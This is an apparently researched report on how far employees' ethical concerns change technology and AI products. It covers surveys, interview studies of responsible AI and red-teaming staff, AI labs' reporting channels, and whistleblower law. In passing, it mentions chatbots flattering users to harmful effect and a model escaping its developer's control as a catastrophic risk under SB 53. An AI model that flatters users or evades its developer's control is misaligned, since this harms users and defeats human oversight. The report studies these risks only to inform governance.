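More than half of the developers surveyed by Miklian and Hoelscher, of the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. In an article on the survey, IT Brew cited a figure of 74% as the basis for reporting that most engineers would "turn a blind eye" when an employer put them in a compromising position.

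Miklian and Hoelscher asked developers what they would do in a hypothetical case where they felt pressure to "restrict certain human freedoms or liberties", such as by building a security feature that could be used to spy on citizens. 74% said they would still build it, and 26% said they would refuse or escalate the issue. Because the question was hypothetical, the 74% does not measure how many developers have built such a feature or how many objected without success.

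The paper blurs this distinction. Its description of the methods mentions asking whether an employer had ever pressed respondents to build such a feature, and how they reacted. The results section gives the 74% only for the hypothetical version, yet Miklian and Hoelscher take it to suggest that most developers "still comply with problematic directives". People often misjudge how they would behave under pressure, so the answers are weak evidence of what developers actually do.

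The figure also does not show how many developers would keep quiet, since a developer can object to a feature and then build it. Over half of those at social media and advertising technology firms said they would build it "without significant objection", a higher share than elsewhere. This suggests that some of the others would have complied under protest. The 26% also combines developers who would escalate a concern with those who would refuse the task. Escalating takes the concern to someone who may be able to change the design, whereas refusing may only pass the task to a colleague.

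Wording probably matters a great deal here. In the 2021 results reported in swiss made software's *ethics & technology trends*, more than 63% of participants said they would refuse morally questionable work, and about 53% said they would raise their concerns within the company. Calling the work "morally questionable" encourages people to say they would refuse it, while a security feature has legitimate uses even if a government could also misuse it. The two surveys also reached different people in different years, so the gap between 63% and 26% is not evidence that developers have become more compliant.

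The Oslo survey covered the influence of company leaders on design, but not that of other staff. Some 81% of respondents said that the personal beliefs of their chief executive or founder affected the products a great deal or a fair amount. If they are right, whether a concern changes a product depends partly on whether the chief executive or founder already agrees with it. This result does not rule out influence by other staff, since leaders and staff can both shape the same product.

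### Why people misjudge their own influence

A developer who objects and then sees a change may take credit for something that other pressures would have caused anyway. The crane engineer's report identified the fault, but it came after several highly publicised accidents, when his colleagues were already anxious about their simulations. The accidents may explain why they dealt with the fault so eagerly. Respondents may also want to look principled, so those who have just told a researcher that their employer's software is harmful have a reason to add that they did something about it.

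People can also underestimate their influence. If colleagues revive a rejected idea after its author has left, as happened in the health-care team, the author will still report a failure. Managers may adopt a suggestion without saying who made it. A developer who asked for a feature to be dropped may not count a smaller safeguard as a success.

One engineer interviewed by Widder and colleagues could reasonably have said either that speaking up changed the product or that it didn't. His manager wanted an app that tracked workers' location at all times. The engineer proposed switching the tracking off when workers left the site, but the manager rejected this as too much work. The engineer later resigned and heard that the client had cancelled his project. His departure may have stopped it, though for a reason unrelated to privacy. He thought a resignation could make a client doubt the consulting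 firm's ability to manage the work.

Staff departures can also distort the overall results. The Oslo survey's question about regret covered only respondents' current companies, so it missed projects that had already driven people to leave. If people whose managers ignore them are more likely to quit, surveys of current staff will make companies look more responsive than they are. It isn't possible to say whether this outweighs the errors in the other direction. A larger sample would not help, because it would reduce random error but leave these biases in place.

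Researchers could reduce the problem by asking about one recent concern instead of a general impression: what the person wanted changed, who decided, and what the company released. They could then ask the manager the same questions, much as Burris and colleagues did with their pairs of speakers and listeners, and compare both accounts with the product's change history.

### How far the results apply to AI researchers

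No known survey asks staff at the companies building the most capable AI models how often their concerns changed a model. The closest is *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer, 2025), which surveyed 414 people in 43 countries about their ethical perceptions, practices and knowledge. The respondents worked in AI development, but their roles ranged from managers and analysts to security and privacy experts. In *Shaping AI from within*, Selling and Strimling (2026) reviewed the literature on AI developers' power over the technology and judged current research on these developers limited and often contradictory.

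Andrew Duca, who founded a tax software company, told IT Brew that developers now worry about finding another job if they lost theirs. Hirschman's theory implies that AI researchers who could easily join a rival may have more bargaining power. But Duca also said that very high pay leads people to overlook a lot, a point that applies at least as much to leading AI researchers.

Ordinary software developers also usually object to a particular feature that somebody has requested, and can see whether the company drops it. About three-quarters of the people surveyed by Olson and colleagues said they always or mostly had a clear idea of how their code would fit into the product. A model's behaviour comes out of training, and may be something nobody requested. Nobody at OpenAI, for example, had asked for its models to mention goblins. An AI researcher's concern is therefore often a prediction, which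 managers can more easily dismiss. If the predicted problem never appears, the researcher may not know whether the warning helped or was mistaken, so self-reported influence is probably even less reliable in AI development than in ordinary software.

Some AI researchers can also act on a concern themselves by writing a test or filtering training data, where an ordinary developer would need a manager's approval. Companies employ others to look for risks, and interviews with AI ethics professionals are better evidence about them than any of these surveys. The survey results apply most directly to narrow faults in AI products, such as a chatbot app that collects more personal data than it needs. They are poor evidence of what happens when a researcher argues that a company should not train its next model, which is closer to the objection raised by the engineer at the payday lender.

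## Interviews with ethics and safety staff about product decisions

Some technology companies employ people to look for ethical and safety problems in their AI products. Raising concerns is part of their job, so interviews with them are most informative about what happens next, when someone with authority hears a concern and decides whether to change the product.

In the main study, Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed 26 people who did such work or had done it in the previous three years. The interviews ran from February to July 2023, starting a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Half of the participants were at social media companies and half at companies that sell mainly to other businesses. Most were product managers or engineers. The researchers left out legal and policy staff, as well as scientists who never dealt with product teams, because they wanted to hear from the people closest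 to the products.

The interviews covered whether ethics staff had made their methods a regular part of the company's work and whether products had changed as a result. The answers to the first question were fairly encouraging, but products changed much less reliably. At the more advanced companies, product teams had to submit risk assessments and test results before a launch, and reviewers checked them at several stages. One such review began as an optional exercise, and ethics staff had to go from team to team asking people to take part. It became compulsory once the company's leaders backed it.

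### Measuring a problem and fixing it

Ethics staff had far more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them. One team built a fairness measure into its company's A/B testing platform, so engineers testing a change could see its effect on fairness alongside its effect on the business. But a team member said that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another".

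The product team loses very little when someone measures a problem, but fixing it can delay a launch, use up engineers' time or remove something customers like. The product and ethics teams may therefore not discover that they disagree until the ethics team asks for a change. One company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures brought in an applied scientist to deal with possible harms in a major new product. The scientist summed up the instructions as "You have 3 months before we ship", with the warning that it didn't matter what the team found.

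Interviewees described their measurements in detail but often admitted knowing little about how product teams then made decisions. Many thought their main contribution was providing information. The applied scientist was frustrated when product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but still believed that product managers should have the final say, because a model also has to be useful and affordable to run.

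Staff need some cooperation even to measure a system. The same scientist could not get access to the system as users would experience it and could audit it only by writing scripts that collected its outputs. In another case, the engineers who had built a model had left, and nobody remaining understood all of it.

Ahlawat and colleagues recommend that companies count how often managers approve an update that exceeds the limit on a bias measure. If tests flagged 50 updates in a year and the company released 45 of them unchanged, the testing would have had little effect on its products.

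Outside auditors face the same obstacle. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms had made recommendations that nobody carried out. That figure counts anyone with even one ignored recommendation, so it doesn't show what share of recommendations were ignored.

### Deadlines and quick patches

Product teams usually worked towards goals between two weeks and three months away. Ethics staff needed more time because they had to anticipate problems and build the means to deal with them. They also tended to join projects late. One person Ali and colleagues interviewed thought that most of a product team's annoyance came from hearing major objections near the end of a project, and that it would disappear if the two sides talked earlier.

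Late involvement limits what staff ask for as well as what they get. One interviewee in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues had found that product teams nearly always left responsible AI until the end of development. This person therefore concentrated on fixes still possible at that point and spent less time recommending bigger ones, such as collecting new data. When staff adapt this way, product teams don't have to reject the bigger fixes, because no one has pressed for them.

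Fixes added at the end of development often leave the cause of the problem in place. One company introduced a blocklist, which stops a system from handling listed content, before public demonstrations of some important new products. The blocklist broke other systems at the company, a sign that nobody had tested it properly. An applied scientist believed that product teams choose such patches "9 times out of 10" when responsible AI staff are not involved, though this was an impression, not a count. Patches can also cause harm. A filter that blocks every answer mentioning a particular group may stop some abuse but also make the group disappear from the product.

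A quick patch can be reasonable when no better remedy is ready, as when the Smart Compose team banned gendered pronouns. But once a patch is in place, finding a better remedy may no longer seem urgent. Some ethics staff dealt with this by negotiating a schedule, with essential fixes before the launch and the rest spread over later releases. Even so, product teams repeatedly put off long-term ethics work that was not among their formal goals.

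Interviewees who worked on generative AI at different companies said their companies already knew about some of the faults that dominated the news after a launch, but had given them low priority. Some interviewees defended the decision to launch, arguing that a company has to see how people use a product, and one agreed with an employer's decision to present a new technology as experimental.

### The compromise over a generative AI product

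The applied scientist also described a dispute over the release of a generative AI product. The ethics team had assessed how people might misuse it and wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs. The product team refused to reduce that capability at all because it saw it as an exciting feature to sell. After negotiation, the product team kept the feature but accepted the ethics team's more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system.

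The ethics team succeeded if any change to the product counts as success, and its members could truthfully report such a change in a survey. But they failed to get the restriction they argued over. The product team may have accepted only the recommendations that were easiest for it to adopt.

Only one participant's account of the dispute is available, and Ahlawat and colleagues do not report whether anyone later misused the feature. The ethics team may have overestimated the danger. The case still shows how a company can partly accept a concern, which would not show up in a yes-or-no answer about influence.

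### Arguments that moved product teams

Ethics staff had the most success when they could point to a law. One interviewee said that if a lawyer says something is legally required, this "will override any amount of executive disgruntlement". Some companies had whole teams working on fairness in advertising or on documentation that legislation required. A law attaches definite consequences for the company to a harm that is otherwise speculative, and lawyers have authority that ethics staff lack.

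Ethics staff could also present a concern as a matter of product quality. One, whom Ali and colleagues call Kate, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams, and told them she was there to help make a better product. Staff at social media companies looked for remedies that would keep people on the platform or even increase their use of it. Some framed concerns this way as a tactic, but others sincerely believed that an ethical product was one that worked equally well for everybody.

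During public crises, such as elections, unrest or damaging press coverage, companies wanted fast action and let ethics staff make changes that product teams would normally resist. Some of these changes lasted. One engineer developed a way to distinguish types of sensitive content during such periods, which led to a broader project on sensitive content.

These successes are hard to credit to staff alone, since the law or the crisis may explain why the company acted at all. Staff probably had more influence over which remedy it chose. Their influence is also harder to trace when they argue for a fairness fix on quality grounds, because the company may record it as an ordinary improvement.

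Concerns that involve no legal risk and conflict with the product's goals fare worst. A product manager who worked on fairness told Ahlawat and colleagues that there was "virtually no way" to get such work done. An engineer wanted to promote better local content to encourage civic engagement, but the product team objected that such a small share of content would not improve its main metrics. Compliance work also drew people away from other concerns. One interviewee's team worked on explaining AI decisions to users until it was reassigned to legal compliance. The interviewee felt that the team then served the company rather than the people using its products.

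A concern about what a system is trained to pursue is likely to fall into this group. An intern whom Ali and colleagues call James worked at a company whose business depended on keeping users engaged. His job was to measure the merits of adding "friction", or deliberately making some activity on the platform slower or harder. To persuade the company, his team had to prove that it would lose more money without the friction than with it. He saw no evidence that strong while he was there. The company did not require similar proof that pursuing engagement was harmless, so the existing objective stayed in place.

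### Personal risk and reorganisations

Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and online events in 2022. The ethics workers found most colleagues agreeable but lacked support from senior people. One former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president was willing to defend the ethics team when it got in the way of somebody's launch.

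Without that backing, ethics staff relied on personal relationships. A man the researchers call Dave would find out who had the most influence in a product team, so that the right people were in the room when he presented his results. This kind of work is easy to lose, and James, who had three bosses during a three-month internship, could not find out what earlier staff had tried. Frequent reorganizations also make it less likely that colleagues will remember a rejected idea and revive it, as colleagues in the health-care team did.

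Ethics staff could also damage their own careers by delaying a product to examine a concern, because companies judged people on launches and on measures such as revenue or monthly users. Dave had started the AI ethics work at a previous employer. He left because he expected to be the one who had to expose any serious problem that surfaced around a launch, and he had no protection. He thought people who were often quite junior should not have to make such a decision.

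Several interviewees said the pressure was worse for people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work. A Black woman said that because of her position, she had to stay diplomatic when she faced hostile remarks. The survey in which Black developers reported more influence than White ones does not contradict her account, because it measured how often people affected the product, not how much strain this put on them.

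Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed practitioners at major companies that developed or used AI, and asked what helped and what hindered their work. Ahlawat and colleagues summarise the main obstacles in that study as weak decision-making structures that left nobody accountable, and projects chosen haphazardly in reaction to events. Three years later, they found many of the same problems in companies that by then had more formal procedures.

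Interviewees mostly wanted more authority and resources. Those in the study by Ali and colleagues asked for compulsory reviews early in development, money and staff for tasks such as relabelling data, and the power to require changes before a launch. Ahlawat and colleagues recommend that product and ethics teams share goals, and that ethics teams have their own engineers to build fixes. These proposals match the obstacles, but neither study compared companies that had adopted them with companies that had not.

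### Whose evidence counts

Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, examined what makes colleagues take an ethical concern seriously. He drew on 75 interviews, conducted between early 2021 and late 2023, with people who built, studied or campaigned about technology. He argues that teams give weight to numbers and outside authorities but discount what people know from their own lives.

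One participant was the only woman of colour on a team that made virtual reality software, which showed users a pair of white hands. She asked for a choice of skin colours and for a way to use the product with one hand, which a well-known competitor already offered. First she cited research suggesting that more inclusive features would bring users back. When that failed, she explained how it felt to see white hands in place of her own. She was careful not to press too hard, because she feared that colleagues would treat the problem as peculiar to her. The team made the hands grey but built neither feature, and she was told that nobody had asked for them.

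Widder treats the grey hands as a way to avoid discussing skin colour at all. The change meant users no longer saw white hands by default, but it did not give her what she had asked for. The case only partly supports his argument, since the team was no more impressed by the research she cited than by her experience. "Nobody" apparently meant no paying customer, so a lack of commercial demand may have mattered more than the type of evidence she brought.

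His interviews about model cards are more direct evidence. A model card is a short document that describes a model's intended uses, test results and limitations. One engineer was uneasy that two people might answer the card's ethics questions differently, so his team was building software to fill in as much of the card as possible. Software can fill in an error rate, but it can't judge whether the model should have a particular use, and a reviewer may need to see that two people disagree about that.

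Numbers can also make a concern hard to ignore. Widder acknowledges the effect of *Gender Shades*, a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru that measured how facial recognition performed across gender and skin type. Witnesses later cited the study before the US Congress. But people need an agreed standard to know what to do with the numbers. When one of the ethics workers interviewed by Ali and colleagues recommended fairness tests, engineers asked whether the target was 80% or 85%. Often there was no legal standard, and someone first had to decide what fairness meant for that product.

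### Quiet resistance and routine design work

Some staff try to change a product without lodging an objection. Richmond Wong studied user experience designers and researchers, and in 2021 he called their methods "soft resistance". They make the values in a design visible to colleagues, create occasions to discuss them and gradually change how the team works. They may also use commercial language, for instance by presenting better access for a neglected group as an untapped market. Ahlawat and colleagues, who apply Wong's idea to AI ethics staff, point out that outsiders may find these tactics weak while coworkers see the people using them as radicals.

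Soft resistance probably carries less personal risk than an open challenge, and it can continue for years. But people who always argue in the company's terms may end up serving the company's aims. Ahlawat and colleagues cite Waldman, who concluded that privacy professionals were so constrained by their employers that their work ultimately helped corporate surveillance.

Katie Shilton gives a more hopeful account of how values enter a design. The talk announcement *Katie Shilton*, from MITH, a digital humanities centre at the University of Maryland, describes two projects in which she worked with engineers while observing them. One was at a laboratory developing phone software to track people's locations, habits and behaviour, and the other was on a future design for the internet. The work raised questions about how to avoid surveillance and encourage equity.

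Shilton found that some ordinary design activities, which she calls "values levers", led engineers to discuss ethical questions and agree on an answer. Once a team has accepted privacy as a design criterion, a proposal to collect less data helps meet that criterion and no longer depends on one person's willingness to object. Such agreement may matter a good deal if developers often fail to see their choices as ethical ones. *The Ethical Agency of AI Developers* (2023), an interview study of 40 developers, found that they had some authority to intervene but often did not realise how many ethical decisions they made.

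A team interviewed by Widder added a tutorial to its body-scanning health app after its members recognised, early in development, that a scan might motivate some people but worsen other people's body image. They tested the scanner on one another as part of normal development, which gave them a sense of how it felt to be scanned. The tutorial had several screens, which warned users that they might find the results shocking and explained what each measurement meant. The developer who described this said that concern for the customer motivated the team.

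The tutorial did not threaten the product, and a developer who doubted whether the app should scan bodies at all might have had a harder time. Shilton's laboratory also differed from a company with a launch date, and she notes that leaders and advocates can strengthen the levers, which implies that the levers may not work well without support. Still, some companies have tried something similar. Ahlawat and colleagues describe one that added responsible AI review to its release process, alongside existing reviews for privacy, security and accessibility. Product teams expected the review, so they had to consider possible harms in advance.

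### Generative AI teams since 2023

Responsible AI work has become more formal since the first of these studies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, individual enthusiasts often tested for bias on their own initiative or after a public scandal. Studies from 2023 onwards describe specialised jobs and regular procedures, and more teams now consider bias while deciding what to build. Some companies include good documentation in staff performance targets.

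Most of these comparisons involve different people at different companies, so part of the apparent change could come from whom the researchers interviewed. A study by Vaast, which the review discusses, avoids that problem because she interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They felt that people had come to treat AI ethics as more important. This is evidence of a change in attitudes, which may or may not have affected any product.

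Generative AI has also given some staff new ways to pass on what they notice. Deng and colleagues describe user experience specialists who watched how people interacted with large language models and turned their observations into practical advice for engineers. Other teams built internal databases of faults that users had reported. But the review also records worries that documentation could become an exercise in compliance. Five of its nine authors worked at Microsoft Research, so they know the industry, but their employer has an interest in how the industry is portrayed.

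In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China about "red teaming" generative AI, which means deliberately trying to make a system produce harmful output or fail. The interviewees included testers, engineers, a product manager and university researchers. Red teaming often took place after a product was finished and just before its release. Ethics staff in the United States had complained of the same late timing in 2023, but the two groups are too different to show a trend.

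The way managers defined the job limited what testers could find. At a large social media platform, each member of one team monitored a separate list of keywords for an AI system that wrote comments under users' posts. The team discussed only the assigned words, so nobody would have been responsible for a harm that involved none of those words.

Leaders could also end the testing. An outsourced tester told Ren and colleagues that his team had got a system to invent entertaining reports of weather disasters. The leaders at first thought these could help promote the product on social media. Later they angrily ordered the team to stop its attacks because, he said, they wanted the "blue team", which defends the system, to win. His account leaves open what provoked the order, but it is a clear example of a concern failing because leaders did not want the test to succeed.

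In some of these organisations, however, the same people looked for faults and worked on repairs. An engineer on a fashion app spent her days simulating attacks with colleagues and then working out where and how to fix the problems. This arrangement narrows the gap between finding faults and fixing them, at least when they are small enough for her team to handle. It may also discourage testers from reporting faults that would create a lot of work for them.

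### Who took part in the interviews

Almost everything known about these decisions comes from people's own accounts. Of the 161 studies in the review, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. People who agree to be interviewed may differ from those who decline. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals and interviewed 25. Many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from their company's lawyers. Staff at the most secretive companies are therefore probably underrepresented, and those companies may include the developers of the most capable models.

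It's unclear which way this distorts the results. People who have left or lost their jobs can speak more freely and may have more to complain about, and several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had been through layoffs. But those with the worst experiences may be bound by the strictest agreements. Both research teams also asked interviewees to suggest others, which tends to bring in friends and colleagues with similar views.

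Some of the strongest evidence also comes from very few people. The applied scientist, participant 15, is the source for the three-month deadline, the compromise over the disputed feature and the estimate about quick patches. Other interviewees described similar conflicts, so the general finding doesn't depend on this person, but the most detailed examples do. Because the researchers protected the companies' identities, nobody can check these examples against a product's history.

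A more serious gap is that the interviews leave out the product managers who turned ethics teams down. Ten of the 26 people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed were product or project managers, but they worked on AI ethics themselves. Ethics staff said they often did not see how the final decision was made. A product manager might know that another team later fixed the fault, or that a test had exaggerated it.

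Ali and colleagues interviewed one director who had no ethics role. He said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, because each team had its own standards and reviewed its own launches. He also said he had never noticed an ethical problem close to a launch. Academics had criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. Concerns may never have reached him, or he may not have regarded them as ethical problems.

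The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. Six acquaintances are a tiny sample, but if their experience is common, many concerns may never reach a product manager. Giving ethics staff a veto would not help with products they never see.

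## Reporting channels, legal protection and the cost of speaking up

Ethics staff who rely on personal contacts can lose their route to a decision-maker whenever the company reorganises. A formal reporting channel should survive a reorganisation because it gives staff a fixed recipient for their concerns, and the company usually promises not to punish them for using it. But the strongest of these promises, and most of the laws behind them, protect people who report that someone has broken a rule, and many concerns about the design of an AI system don't involve a broken rule.

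### Channels at five companies

OpenAI (2026) describes its reporting channels in a policy on raising concerns dated 12 January. Anthropic describes its channels in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026), which contains the company's commitments on catastrophic risks. Google DeepMind and xAI described theirs in survey answers that appear in *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's latest company ratings, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), also cover who can stop a release.

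| Channel | Who receives a report | Anonymity | What the company promises to do | Link to release decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety concerns | Compliance team | Yes, through a hotline | Review the concern and say when the review has ended | Compliance may pass the concern to senior leaders, a safety advisory group or a board committee |
| Anthropic, breaches of its scaling policy | Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive | Yes | Investigate promptly, keep a record and update the board every quarter | The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves releases |
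| Google DeepMind | Human resources, an outside third party or a public authority, among others | Yes, with technical protection | Acknowledge within 7 days, update within 30 and give an outcome within 90 | Unclear which internal body could stop a release without the executives |
| xAI | Managers, legal staff, human resources or a public authority | Yes, but with no technical protection specified | No deadlines | No procedure connects a crossed risk threshold to a release decision |

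OpenAI defines a safety concern broadly, as any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, other people or society. Its examples include misleading answers and gaps in the launch process, so a tester's concern that a model flatters its users qualifies. OpenAI encourages staff to start with ordinary discussion, but they can go to Compliance or the anonymous Integrity Line at any time. The company says it cannot see the data that would identify an anonymous caller, though it can exchange messages with that person.

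Compliance staff and subject experts then check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If they find that this is the case, they may leave the decision alone. Under the policy, this check is not a formal investigation. Reports of misconduct get a more demanding process, in which an investigator collects documents and interviews those involved. OpenAI aims to acknowledge these reports within two business days and give an update within 30 days, but sets no such deadlines for safety concerns.

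Misconduct includes intentional violations of OpenAI's AI safety policies. A report that a colleague deliberately skipped a required test should therefore lead to an investigation, while a concern that the required tests overlook a serious harm gets a review. The difference is reasonable because interviews cannot settle a scientific disagreement. But it can leave a concern about a model's objective with the people who chose that objective. Passing the concern to the safety advisory group may not change this, because the company's leaders can override the group. The Future of Life Institute recommends removing that power.

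At Anthropic, staff can report noncompliance to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models. The officer may therefore have approved the decision being reported. To deal with this, the company's policy also lets staff report to at least one other executive, and to a board member when the report concerns the officer's own conduct. If an investigation confirms a breach that creates a material safety risk, the company must promptly tell the board.

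The channel covers only breaches of the scaling policy. AIWI, a group that supports people who raise concerns inside AI companies, noted in its review that Anthropic handles other misconduct under separate policies. Anthropic (2026) has since added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists two other channels for concerns outside the scaling policy: an emergency alert system for harmful uses and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements.

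A channel for reporting breaches also covers less when the company weakens its commitments. The Future of Life Institute criticised the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy for retreating from earlier commitments to pause development. A decision that would have breached the old version may comply with the new one, so an employee who objects to it has no breach to report.

Anthropic's staff can also comment on its Risk Reports, which explain why the company considers it acceptable to continue developing and deploying its models. The company asks staff to look for weak methods and missing evidence. Their feedback goes with the report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, then receive the feedback. They have to approve the report only if the company's case depends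 heavily on its models adding little to the risk that competitors already create.

This process should get dissent to the board even if the chief executive disagrees with it, which few ordinary channels guarantee. But a comment may arrive when the model is already in use, because Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each release, although a much more capable model requires its own published analysis. In July 2026 the company also stopped guaranteeing the full text to all staff with regular clearance. At least 200 employees still see it, and the others get a lightly redacted version, so they cannot criticise any argument that has been removed.

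Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that its policy explicitly covers safety concerns about conduct that breaks no specific rule, as well as pressure to suppress those concerns. xAI reported that its policy covers only violations of law. An xAI employee worried about a lawful feature that harms users could still tell a manager, but the written policy would offer little support. xAI (2026) lists "employee escalation" among the ways it may learn of a serious incident, and says it may temporarily shut down a system in response. This process is more useful in an emergency than for an objection to how the company trains its next model.

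The Future of Life Institute gave Meta's policy a reasonable score for quality but concluded that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which is a promise not to criticise the company, and by suppressing dissent in other ways. The institute's summary does not specify who receives reports.

### California's SB 53

A company can usually change or ignore its own policy more easily than a law. According to AIWI, internal policies generally do not give employees rights they can enforce in court, and US technology companies typically employ people "at will", which means the company can dismiss them without giving a reason. Staff therefore need a law that makes retaliation illegal.

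California protects whistleblowers in part of the AI industry through Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the Act covers "frontier models", which take more than 10^26 computing operations to train or modify. Since January 2026, it has barred developers of these models from retaliating against certain employees who report either a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Employees need reasonable cause for their belief but do not need proof. They can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, but the list does not include journalists.

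Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also maintain an anonymous internal reporting process, according to CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California’s TFAIA* (2026). The Act requires them to update the person who made the report every month and to inform officers and directors every quarter. These rules guarantee more of a response than OpenAI's policy promises for safety concerns in general. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomed the secure channel and the duty to post notices about employees' rights, but thought the Act fell short overall.

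The Act at first covered very few companies. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists OpenAI and xAI as the only developers publicly known to have passed the computing threshold by 26 January 2026, and OpenAI as the only one that also met the revenue test. Companies have trained new models since then, so the list is probably longer now.

### Harms that the law may miss

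SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A designer who notices that a chatbot encourages lonely users to stay online may not qualify, even if they understand the problem as well as anyone at the company.

The harm itself may not qualify either. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve conduct the Act lists, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. If a chatbot's flattery led 200 people, in separate conversations, to stop taking their medication, the total harm would be large but difficult to describe as a single incident or to match to the listed conduct.

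Legal protection is even harder to get for concerns about a badly chosen objective, since a company may lawfully train a model to maximise how long people use it. More general laws can help when the consequences are illegal. California's labour code protects employees who report suspected violations of state or federal law to a manager or the authorities, so an engineer who believes a product deceives consumers may have protection even if SB 53 doesn't apply.

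The law can also cover a concern because a company made a promise about it. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, report fines of up to $1 million for each violation of the framework, but say that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. In its framework, xAI says that it trains its models against sycophancy as part of its work on loss of control. If xAI is large enough to be covered, an employee who found that it had stopped this training might be able to report a violation, but someone at a company whose framework doesn't mention sycophancy could not do so on that basis.

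### European and US federal rules

The European Union's whistleblower directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in many fields. Since August 2026, it has also covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. The directive protects more people than SB 53 does, including former employees, job applicants, contractors and suppliers. Whoever runs an internal reporting channel under the directive must acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months.

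European protection still depends on a possible breach of law, but the relevant law covers more harm to users. For example, the AI Act prohibits deliberately manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. An employee who believes a chatbot does this can report a suspected breach without showing catastrophic harm. An employee whose only concern is that a reward signal gives too much weight to user approval would have a much weaker case.

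The directive can also protect a disclosure to the press, but only in limited circumstances. Those that OpenAI's policy summarises for its European staff include an earlier report that produced no appropriate action in time, an imminent danger to the public, and a reasonable fear that involving the authorities would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence.

The United States has no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI companies. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley in May 2025, would prohibit retaliation against employees and contractors who report AI-related violations of federal law, serious dangers to the public, or security failures that could let others steal the technology. Workers who faced retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and, if it took too long, go to court. Employers could not use a contract to remove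 these rights. Unless the bill passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The bill would protect staff in every state, regardless of how much computing power their company had used. But it refers to a "substantial and specific danger". Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that this standard, which already exists in a law for government contractors, is hard to meet for AI because experts disagree about the risks and when they might appear. She discusses a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. That would help protect disclosures about uncertain dangers, but not about ordinary harm to users.

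### Pay, secrecy and careers

Even an employee with legal protection may lose money by speaking up. OpenAI staff receive part of their pay as equity, a stake in the company that they earn over several years. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing employees who refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI could lose equity they had already earned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, risked losing nearly $2 million.

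OpenAI reversed its position within weeks. It told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, it also said it was removing some of the harsher wording from its agreements. In the 2025 survey, the company said it no longer used non-disparagement clauses, except where an employee and the company had agreed not to criticise each other. The pressure on OpenAI had come from the press and former staff, so the episode provides little evidence of how well its internal channels worked.

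In July 2024 whistleblowers also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, to investigate OpenAI's agreements with staff, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* reports their allegation that staff could face penalties for raising concerns with federal regulators and had to give up their right to whistleblower compensation. OpenAI's current policy allows staff to report to outside authorities without telling the company first. The allegation and the later policy are consistent with a change in the rules, but they do not show how often staff stayed silent because of the old ones.

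Confidentiality still limits what staff can tell the public. OpenAI (2026) says that current and former employees may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures the law protects. The company has a legitimate reason, since technical details could help a competitor or a hostile government. But the evidence that a training method causes harm may itself be a trade secret. Platformer suggested that confidentiality agreements could explain why current and former staff who publicly warned about AI risks in 2024 gave so few specifics.

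Under Anthropic's scaling policy, no non-disparagement clause will prevent current or former employees from raising safety concerns about the company or from disclosing that the clause exists. An employee can therefore raise these concerns in general terms, but may still have to leave out the confidential details that would persuade an outsider.

Equity can discourage dissent even when nobody threatens to take it away. If an employee holds $2 million in shares and expects a delayed launch to reduce the company's value by 5%, the delay would cost that employee $100,000 on paper. Equity can also encourage dissent, because employees who think a disaster would cost the company far more than a delay have a financial reason to speak up. It probably discourages speaking up when the expected harm falls mainly on users and is unlikely to damage the company.

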